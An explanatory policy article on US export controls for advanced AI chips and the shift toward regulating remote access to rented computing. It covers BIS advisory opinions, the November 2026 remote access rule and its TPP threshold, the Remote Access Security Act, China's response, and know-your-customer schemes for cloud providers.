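# Which AI uses and users should move first from border controls to controls on computing access

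## How export controls follow goods, and why rented computing falls outside them

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to which foreign countries and people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian products with military uses. In October 2022, BIS put the chips that train and run large AI systems under these controls, mainly to keep them from China. It revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

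Export controls follow the chip, but a company can use a chip's computing power without having the chip. It can rent time on one in another country and receive the results over a network. *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (Brookings, 2024) compares this to a Google search, which gives people answers without their knowing where the servers are.

A border control applies when an item, software or technical data goes to a place or a person, whatever happens to it afterwards. A compute-centric control applies when somebody uses computing power, wherever the chips are, and depends on who the user is, how much they use, for how long and for what. Governments that want to add compute-centric controls have to decide whose use to cover first.

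### One chip, step by step

Suppose an exporter sells an H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, to a buyer abroad. BIS's guide for exporters, *Steps for Using the EAR*, bases the exporter's obligations on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

The exporter first classifies the chip by looking it up on the Commerce Control List. The H100 falls under 3A090, the entry for the most powerful AI chips (the 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods). Servers built around such chips fall under 4A090. Products that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and most of them ship without a licence.

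The exporter next checks the destination. For most listed items, this means consulting a Country Chart, where an X for a given country and reason for control means that the shipment needs a licence. For advanced chips, BIS names groups of countries instead. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China and, with it, Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS names Macau separately. So an H100 shipped to Shanghai needs a licence, but one shipped to a Japanese company in Tokyo ordinarily does not.

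The recipient can change that answer. If the Tokyo buyer belongs to a group headquartered in Beijing, the exporter needs a licence after all, because BIS considers where the ultimate parent company is based as well as the delivery address. BIS restated this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It also lists persons with whom exporters may not deal, and it restricts certain uses through end-use controls, which require a licence because of what an item will be used for, whatever its destination. The fifth fact is the conduct around the deal. Financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project can rule out a transaction even if the goods are harmless. The restrictions on persons, uses and conduct apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, whereas the Country Chart matters only for items on the Commerce Control List.

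If the exporter needs a licence and no standing exception fits, it applies to BIS. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain chips to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must run know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Through such conditions, BIS can govern the remote use of a chip that needed an export licence. The H100 that went to Tokyo without a licence carries no such conditions. Since November 2026, however, a data centre that already has its chips needs a licence if it starts renting computing on a large scale to companies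 from D:5 countries or Macau.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps its authority over a chip after delivery. Items of US origin stay subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever they go. The EAR also cover foreign-made products that contain enough controlled American content, and some that are the direct product of American technology or equipment, which is how the rules apply to chips made in Taiwan. If a chip is delivered to Tokyo, sending it on to Shanghai is a reexport and needs a licence, as a direct shipment would. Changing its user or use within Japan is an in-country transfer.

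The EAR also covers some transfers of knowledge that cross no border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, giving controlled technology to a Spanish national in the United States is a deemed export, and giving it to an Italian national in Spain is a deemed reexport, according to an archived BIS training script, the *Deemed Exports Transcript*. The rule does not cover US permanent residents or fundamental research of the sort that scientists ordinarily publish, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

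The deemed export rule controls access to technical knowledge, but not the use of a chip. Under the rule, showing a Chinese engineer in California the controlled design files of an H100 is an export to China. The rule doesn't cover letting the same engineer run a program on an H100, because running a program doesn't reveal how to make the chip.

### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) decided how export controls apply to rented computing long before it was widely seen as a route to AI. In October 2008 an enquirer asked BIS about "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers send data to someone else's machines for processing. BIS answered on 13 January 2009 that selling computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything to the user. If the provider also sends the customer software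 that is not publicly available, or unpublished manuals and instructions, the EAR can apply to those items but not to the computing itself.

BIS's reasoning about who the exporter is was stranger. When a customer abroad downloads the results of a computation, something does leave the country. BIS reasoned that the provider is not the exporter because the customer gets the main benefit. But an exporter under the EAR must be a person in the United States, so the foreign customer cannot be the exporter either. Unless that customer has an American agent, nobody is the exporter under the letter's reasoning. Later summaries often shorten this to "the customer is the exporter", which is right only for customers in the United States.

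The same letter narrowed an existing access control. One licence exception, APP, let firms ship certain computers abroad without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. The enquirer pointed out that a cloud assigns work to whatever machines are free, so no one can tell whether a given user has used a given computer. BIS agreed that the condition was impractical and dropped it for clouds in which individual systems cannot be told apart. It added that providers need not ask customers their nationality.

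An American still needs a licence, even for a service outside the EAR, if they know it will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge here includes awareness that such assistance is highly probable. The enquirer described a business that cannot see what its customers run, and a provider in that position will seldom have such knowledge. BIS also reminded the enquirer that Treasury sanctions might apply separately.

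BIS's opinion of 11 January 2011, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (listed in its archived *Advisory Opinions*), considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when its foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers have stored. BIS concluded that a provider who is not an exporter makes no deemed export either. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that the word "deemed" is there because a person who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is treated as an exporter whether or not he is one. Burns seems to be right about the wording of the regulation, since it defines a deemed export by the release of technology, and letting a foreign administrator read a file in Virginia looks much like a release. Still, the opinion was the only official guidance available. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine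 (2013) observed that no other principal US export agency had yet issued any on cloud computing.

In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reasoning from machines to programs in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, which concerned customers who use an application on a US server without downloading it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of a foreigner running Photoshop that way, with much the same result as if the program were on a local disk. BIS found no export of software, because the user only sends data in and gets processed data back, though it said technology might still be exported in the process. The enquirer had asked about certain encryption software that some foreign governments could not download without a licence, and BIS replied that they could use it on an American server without one.

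Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), credit the 2014 opinion with letting the online software business grow without each customer interaction becoming a possible export. They also stress that all three letters are narrow, since each answers one set of facts and concerns providers rather than users. BIS never meant the letters as general rules for cloud computing, but providers had little other guidance for more than a decade.

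### Where the law does treat access as a transfer

The 2009 reasoning would seem odd under data protection law. ChangHee Kim, a trade compliance specialist, argues in the Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* that data protection law already recognises transfer by access, while export control law remains tied to physical movement and formal disclosure. Kim cites no statute, but European practice supports the claim about data protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company outside Europe can receive a transfer by viewing personal data on a European server, even if it copies nothing.

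Export law already controls some access to information, so the contrast between border controls and access controls is less clear than it first appears. Since 2016 a firm may store controlled technology on foreign servers without this counting as an export, provided the data is unclassified, is encrypted end to end to an approved standard and is not deliberately kept in a D:5 country. The export happens when the firm gives a foreign person the means to read the data, such as a password or decryption key. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the same authorisation for releasing technology through such "access information" as for exporting it.

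Deemed export rules and data protection law both treat access to information as a transfer of it, which is sensible for a blueprint or a medical record. Using a chip remotely is different, because someone who logs in to an H100 gets what it computed, perhaps a trained model, but is no more able to build or own an H100. A rule on access to computing therefore has to regulate the work done, and neither body of law offers a ready way to measure that work.

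When BIS controlled advanced chips in 2022, it did not change how it interpreted the rules for services. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained that controls on items, end users and end uses all attach to goods, software or technology, so none of them covered cloud services. A Chinese cloud company could buy controlled chips for a data centre in Virginia and rent them to customers in China, because the chips never left the United States. The only relevant power CSET found was BIS's authority over "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, whatever they sell. CSET thought this power was weak because separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries of American firms are not US persons, foreign providers could take Americans off their China sales teams, and a provider that never learned where its customers were would not be liable.

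BIS has since narrowed the gap for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips going to, or already in, data centres that rent computing on a large scale to these companies. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), interprets the rule as shrinking the carve-out of 2009 and 2014 without overturning it. A bill before the Senate, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), would give BIS explicit authority over remote access itself.

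### What a customer rents, and how to measure it

"The cloud" covers three different products. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents machines, such as a thousand H100s, installs its own software and trains its own model. The provider knows how many chips are in use and for how many hours, but may know little about the work. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds managed tools for building and running software, so the provider handles more of the process. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished product such as a chatbot and never deals with the chips. The 2009 opinion fits IaaS and the 2014 opinion fits SaaS. A regulator who wants to control access has to say which product is meant, because a licence rule for rented machines could leave chatbot users unaffected, and a rule about chatbots would miss anyone training a model from scratch.

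Export controls depend on quantities as much as on products. BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

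Analysts often restate the TPP of whole data centres in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power, because TPP figures at that scale are hard to picture. According to Wiley, the new US rule sets its threshold for a "significant" volume of computing at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 H100s.

TPP measures a rate of computing, but the total amount can matter more, and that also depends on how long the chips run. Kim compares an organisation that trains a model on 100 chips for six months with another that runs tests on the same hardware for two days. Their TPP is identical, but the first does about ninety times as much computing. Researchers describe the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

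Kim therefore proposes a compute quota, a ceiling on the computing that one actor may use over a stated period. Border controls have no equivalent, because a licence for 100 chips is the same whether the chips run for two days or five years. A quota could let a university use the same machines as a weapons laboratory, but for a fraction of the time. Kim concedes that computing is an incomplete guide to capability, which also depends on data, model design and skilled engineers. Kim would use quotas mainly where sustained access goes into training frontier models.

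### Whom to govern first

No authority could apply such controls to everybody at once. CSET noted that in 2023 cloud providers had no duty to record where their customers were or what they were doing. Strict checks on every account would fall mostly on people of no interest to a security agency. Brookings gave the example of American universities, where foreign nationals made up 74% of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72% in computer and information sciences, according to a 2021 count. If broad new controls made it risky to let those students work with advanced AI, universities would have to cut back their research or divide it by citizenship. Kim, who favours controls on access, would pilot them in a few high-risk fields before going further, which requires a criterion for choosing those fields.

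A regulator can classify computing customers and their uses in four ways. It can go by nationality or ownership, using a person's passport or the country where a company's ultimate parent is based. It can go by role, with different rules for students, resellers of cloud capacity and developers of frontier models. It can go by purpose, treating weapon design differently from ranking products in an online shop. It can also go by level of risk, usually estimated from the amount of computing or the model's abilities. Most proposals mix these criteria. BIS's new rule combines ownership with quantity and exempts commercial recommender systems, an exemption based on purpose.

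There are five main positions on where to begin:

- Start with large-scale computing rented by companies from embargoed countries, since those companies already need a licence to obtain the same chips physically.
- Start with very large training runs, whoever the customer is, on the ground that a dangerous model is dangerous in anyone's hands and that runs of this size are few.
- Start with military, intelligence and critical-infrastructure uses, where the link between computing and harm is most direct.
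- Start with access to the most capable models, because a customer who can use a finished model has no need to rent chips and train one.
- Keep the border as the main control, because inspectors can count and trace chips more easily than they can judge what happens on them, and add rules on access only where shipments leave a gap.

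## Starting with large-scale computing rented by companies from embargoed countries

A company headquartered in Beijing needs a US licence to buy H100s, even if it wants them delivered to Tokyo. Until November 2026 it could rent the same chips in Tokyo without one. People who would start with this customer argue that, for consistency, a company barred from buying the chips should not be able to rent them. The new control is meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) In the rule itself, the bureau called the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

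The argument is strongest for training, because a developer that trains a model on rented chips can download it when the lease ends and is then about as well placed as if it had owned the chips. These customers are also convenient for a regulator to start with. The licensing system already sorts buyers by where their ultimate parent is based, so BIS did not have to create a new class of customer. A provider that leases hundreds of chips to one company also has a contract and invoices, and usually knows who is paying.

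Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice. The rule followed in November, and BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

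BIS argues that large amounts of computing can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. A model that could do these things would be just as dangerous if a company in Brazil had trained it. The case for starting with D:5 companies therefore also depends on their governments being hostile and able to use what the companies build.

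One fair objection to treating a lease like a sale is that a provider in Osaka can monitor how many chips a tenant uses and end the lease, whereas a buyer in Shanghai keeps the chip for years and can use it for anything. Someone who would forbid the sale could therefore reasonably allow the lease on conditions, and the rule allows for this.

### From the sale of the chips to the lease

Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Osaka, and one of its customers will be the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The seller already had to ask who would receive the chips, and under the rule it must also ask who will rent them.

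Under the new § 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in D:5 countries or Macau. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Indirect access counts, so the Osaka company could not avoid the rule by leasing to a reseller in Singapore that leases to the Chinese developer. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in online shops.

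Morrison Foerster note that § 744.24 covers AI chips and the servers built around them, with associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The section also limits the *de minimis* provisions, which ordinarily place a foreign-made product outside the EAR if it contains only a small share of controlled American content. A reexporter who knows that the product is going to a data centre of this kind cannot rely on those provisions, however small the share.

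As in the 2009 opinion, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. BIS can also infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. Only the seller's knowledge at the time of the transaction counts. If the Osaka company says it will serve only Japanese banks, and nothing suggests otherwise, the seller needs no licence under § 744.24, even if the company changes its plans a year later. But BIS requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

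If the Osaka company changes its plans, it needs the licence itself, because the new use is an in-country transfer. Suppose the Chinese developer starts with 500 H100s, or about 7.9 million TPP, and asks for 300 more the following spring. The lease would then total about 12.6 million TPP, and the Osaka company would need a licence before agreeing, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies to whoever holds the chips, including someone who had no part in the original sale.

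BIS dealt separately with existing leases. A data centre that was providing significant computing to these customers before the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". The wording is odd, because BIS could have said that continuing without a licence would break the law. A likely explanation is that it is harder to show that a transfer has occurred when an existing tenant keeps using the same chips in the same way. BIS can still threaten to withhold the next shipment, and an operator that needs new chips every year or two would take that seriously.

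The operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Public comments close on 19 January 2027, so operators will have to prepare applications before they know whether BIS will change the rule in response.

BIS also put pressure on the countries that host the data centres. It will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences it listed include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

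### Renting may be easier to license than buying

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, which is milder than its policy on some purchases. Its January 2026 chip rule (Federal Register, 2026) set a presumption of denial for exports to companies with headquarters or a parent in D:5 countries or Macau, including those that would use the chips elsewhere. The Chinese developer's Tokyo subsidiary should therefore expect a refusal if it applies to buy 1,000 H100s, but if the Osaka company applies to lease it the same number, BIS will consider the application on its merits.

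This departs from the slogan that companies should not be able to rent what they may not buy. It is defensible if BIS uses licences to impose conditions that suit a lease, such as a limit on its length, reports on use or a right to end access. Licences without such conditions would let the companies rent what BIS presumes they should not buy. If BIS refuses nearly everyone, the rule will be close to a ban. The target is clear from § 744.24, but the rule's severity will depend on how BIS decides each application.

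### Who counts towards the threshold

The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies only to the computing that a data centre provides to companies from embargoed countries. A data centre with 1,000 H100s, all leased to a Chinese developer, therefore needs a licence under § 744.24, while one with 50,000 H100s and no such customers does not.

When several Chinese companies rent from the same data centre, it is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. Suppose ten unrelated companies lease 100 H100s each. Each has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. In one passage the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of significant computing for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, but elsewhere it wrote of significant volumes supplied to "companies". The word "aggregate" in the threshold could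 mean adding up customers or just adding up chips. A cautious operator would add its customers' computing together.

Operators must also add up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot put 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Fukuoka, connect them and treat them as two small leases. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. That advice makes sense if BIS might otherwise count a shared pool of chips when nobody can tell whose work runs where. BIS dropped its nationality condition for clouds in 2009 because of the same difficulty.

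The threshold applies to each supplier separately, though, so a Chinese developer could lease 700 H100s from each of four unconnected companies and have 2,800 in all without any supplier reaching it. The developer would struggle to train one large model across them, because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly, but it could easily run many separate experiments or serve a finished model to the public.

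### What 760 H100s can do

The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16, the bit length of the numbers commonly used in training, gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives, so a training run might achieve 40% of this, or 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. That is about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP per day.

| Size of training run | Time on about 760 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
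|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | about 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | just over a year | about 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | more than ten years | about 32,000 |

For comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer with one lease just below the American threshold would need over a year to reach that amount. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time, but even then a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than five years.

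The threshold is therefore far below what the largest training runs need. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in three months takes about 43 times as many chips. If BIS had meant to stop only those runs, it could have set the threshold at 10,000 H100s without affecting most Chinese customers. At 760, it also covers medium-sized developers, companies that adapt existing models and businesses that need many chips to serve their users. In effect, BIS has targeted Chinese customers that rent on an industrial scale, whether or not they are building a frontier model.

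That fits its focus on running models as well as training them. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two operations per parameter to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs 200 billion operations per token. Producing text tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, but even at 10% of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s can generate about 375,000 tokens per second, or 32 billion a day. A lease can therefore be large enough to run a frontier model even if it is far too small to train one.

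BIS describes the threshold as a volume of computing, but it is a rate, so it doesn't depend on how long a lease lasts. A company that leases 2,000 H100s for one day has 31.6 million TPP, well over the threshold, while a company that leases 700 H100s for a year stays under it and does about 128 times as much computing. BIS could fix this by multiplying TPP by the length of the lease, as a compute quota would. However, a rate is easier to check, because an operator can count the chips assigned to a customer without predicting how long the customer will stay.

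### Data centres inside the United States

Although the rule is about access, BIS can require a licence only when hardware moves or its use abroad changes. This limit determines whether the rule covers data centres in the United States.

Section 744.24 seems to cover only data centres outside the United States, although BIS wrote that it applies to data centres "wherever located". In the same document, BIS refers repeatedly to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres, and the structure of the EAR also supports the narrower reading. The section requires a licence for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. When an American company sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, there is no export because nothing leaves the country. Reexports run between foreign countries and in-country transfers happen within one, so neither covers chips shipped from Taiwan to Virginia. On this reading, "wherever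 located" means in any foreign country, including a close ally.

If that is right, the Virginia arrangement that CSET described in 2023 still needs no licence under § 744.24, while the Osaka company needs permission to lease 800 H100s to a Chinese developer. There is some reason to worry less about the Virginia site, because American authorities can inspect it and compel its owner to hand over records, which they can't easily do in Osaka. But a model is equally useful in Beijing wherever it was trained. The difference in licensing also gives Chinese developers a reason to move their leases to the United States, which would benefit American cloud companies and do little for the rule's stated purpose.

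### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

RASA would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR, to add remote access to the activities that BIS may control. BIS could then regulate that access without first having to find a shipment.

The House bill defines remote access broadly. The Congressional Research Service summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* describes it as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. BillTrack50 adds that the person must be in a different place from the item and that the access must pose a serious risk to national security. Its summary covers access that is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. It would be a significant change if BIS applied the negligence standard to providers. An operator who never suspected that a customer had a Chinese parent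 company may have a defence under § 744.24, but could be liable under a negligence standard for failing to check.

| | Remote access rule | RASA, House version |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | Export, reexport or in-country transfer of chips | Access to an item over a network |
| Items | Advanced AI chips and servers, with related software and technology | Any item under US jurisdiction |
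| Customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau | Any foreign person |
| Chips in the United States | Probably outside | Inside |
| Minimum | More than 12,000,000 TPP | A serious risk to national security |
| Legal force | In force since 19 November 2026 | Passed by the House only |

The bill is wider than the rule in most respects. "Item" in export law includes software and technology as well as goods, so BIS could write rules for controlled programs that customers use online, which would reverse its 2014 opinion. The bill would let BIS regulate rented machines, managed platforms and finished software, provided the customer gains access to a controlled item and the risk is serious enough. The current rule plainly covers rented machines, but it is less clear whether a Chinese company that sends millions of questions a day to a chatbot hosted in Osaka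 has "indirect access" to the chips it runs on.

The bill may be narrower than the remote access rule in one respect. Export law does not ordinarily treat a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person, even if its parent is in Beijing. If such a company rented chips in Osaka, the remote access rule would cover it because of its parent, but a rule limited to foreign persons might not.

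RASA would establish BIS's power to regulate computing rentals, but it would not immediately block any. BIS would still have to decide which items, users and quantities to regulate, and whom to regulate first. It could copy the present threshold, add data centres in the United States, or start with a different group.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House used suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs.

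That committee already had a companion version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), which Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons had introduced on 17 December 2025. It would amend the same statute for the same purpose, "to provide for control of remote access to items". WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it as before the committee in June 2026. Both bills expire with the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027, and if the Senate and House have not agreed on a text by then, supporters will have to introduce a new bill. The rule makes legislation less urgent, since BIS has found a way to regulate the most contested leases without new powers, but BIS still lacks a clear power over chips that never leave the United States.

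### Were the earlier leases legal?

The rule includes assertions by BIS about data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Operators care whether these assertions are correct because a company that broke the law before November 2026 could face penalties even if it obtains a licence now.

The dispute seems to be about what the word "for" means. In guidance of May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that exporters need a licence when advanced chips are "for" companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau. It added that this requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s because a Chinese developer had agreed to rent them all, a broad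 reading would treat the chips as "for" the developer, and the seller would have needed a licence all along. On a narrow reading, the chips were for the Malaysian company because it bought and ran them, and the developer received a service outside the EAR.

The narrow reading has more support, including BIS's own 2009 opinion. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where exporting the chips would have needed a licence. If "for" had always included tenants, BIS would have had little need for § 744.24. The broad reading is more plausible where the tenant paid for the chips, chose them and used all of them, so that the nominal buyer was little more than a front.

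Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that, under the May guidance, bona fide operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. This helps an operator that bought in good faith, but it is less useful to one that bought its chips to serve its main tenant, because BIS could question whether that operator was bona fide.

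Companies can raise these points in the public comments. Morrison Foerster suggest that the industry consider commenting particularly on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres, and that companies could also approach BIS directly or through trade associations. The comments could change the rule considerably, since counting each customer separately would exempt many small leases that a combined count would cover.

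### China's response

The Chinese government objected on 17 November, the day after BIS released the text. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry directly addressed remote access, accusing the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) noted that the ministry did not specify any countermeasures.

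The complaint about the rule's long-arm jurisdiction is accurate, because an American agency now decides whether a Japanese company may lease computers in Osaka to another company in Tokyo. The United States already had this kind of power, since it has long required licences for reexports of its chips between foreign countries. But now the Osaka company can need permission even when its chips stay where they are.

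The rule took effect on 19 November, an awkward date for both governments because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that day. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that both leaders were warm in public, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the talks. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told reporters that officials in Beijing blamed divisions within the US administration for the latest curbs. She argued in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that this gave them a reason to preserve Xi's relationship with Trump and negotiate with the friendlier members of his team.

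China has ways to retaliate. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. These minerals are used in electronics and weapons. The two governments also have until 10 January 2027 to extend their trade truce. Existing data centres have until 17 February to obtain their licences, so BIS may still be deciding which Chinese customers the centres can keep when the truce comes up for renewal.

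## Starting with very large training runs, whoever the customer is

The remote access rule does not stop a data centre in Osaka from renting 50,000 H100s to a Brazilian company, whatever the company trains on them. Some researchers would therefore base the first controls on the size of the training run. A cloud provider would have to identify any customer, from any country, that was about to train a very large model, and in some cases tell the government. Refusals would come later and affect few customers.

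*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) worked out the idea in detail, borrowing from the checks that banks run on their clients. It credited Microsoft and other researchers with suggesting such checks earlier. When BIS asked for comments that autumn on AI development on rented chips, Heim and Egan replied with a shorter version, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). They submitted it as their own view, though Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) then proposed a wider role for cloud providers in enforcing AI law at home as well as abroad.

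### From a threshold to a refusal

Suppose the Brazilian company wants to train a model on H100s in Virginia, and the government has set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Egan supported that figure in 2023 because it exceeded the compute used to train any existing model but would cover the next generation. They calculated that such a run would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, if the chips achieved 40% of their theoretical speed. That is about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour.

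The provider can track the company's progress towards the threshold because it bills by the chip-hour. Heim and Egan suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%, which in this case would come after about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. If the company reaches the threshold without passing the checks, the provider cuts it off. A regulator would first have to decide how to convert chip-hours into FLOP, since a bill shows how long the chips ran but not how much computation they did. At full theoretical speed, 28 million chip-hours would be enough for 10^26 FLOP.

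The provider would identify the customer by collecting proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors. It would also establish who ultimately owns or controls the company, broadly what the computing is for, and whether the company is subletting any of it. Egan and Heim expect this to be easy, because a company that can afford such a lease has already given its bank most of the same documents.

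The provider would then report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Possible signs include unexplained funding, a request for far more computing than leading models need, and strong links to a country of concern. Nationality and ownership therefore still matter, but only after the size of the run has determined who is checked. Heim and colleagues would have the provider keep most records and hand them over under existing legal powers. They also consider automatic reports for large training runs.

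Heim and Egan wanted BIS to stop American providers from supplying above-threshold computing to anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence for items other customers can often buy freely. They opposed cutting off all of China, which they thought would take business from American cloud companies, push customers towards less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own industry. If safety tests on new American models revealed a serious military risk, BIS could extend the ban quickly.

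BIS did nearly the opposite in November 2026, starting with every company from an embargoed country. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is about one sixtieth the size of the cluster that Heim and Egan had described.

### Why rented computing suits this approach

A government that licenses the sale of a chip cannot take the chip back later. A few H100s would add little to what China already has, as Heim and Egan note, but a buyer can build a large cluster from many small shipments. A provider that leases computing power, by contrast, can see a customer's lease growing and end it.

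The best argument for asking for information before prohibiting anything is that a mistaken lease can be stopped partway, while a mistaken sale lasts as long as the chip. If BIS wrongly allows a lease and learns more on the twentieth day of a 60-day run, the provider can still stop the run. Once training ends, though, the customer can download the model. A report that reaches Washington a month later may help investigators, but it can't prevent anything. The identity checks therefore need to be complete before the run begins, or at least well before it reaches the threshold.

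An AI developer might also try to appear below the threshold by splitting its work between accounts or providers. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and people responded by making several smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim want computing providers to share information about customers who split their work this way, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They suggest using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Divided leases are also better suited to separate experiments than to one large training run.

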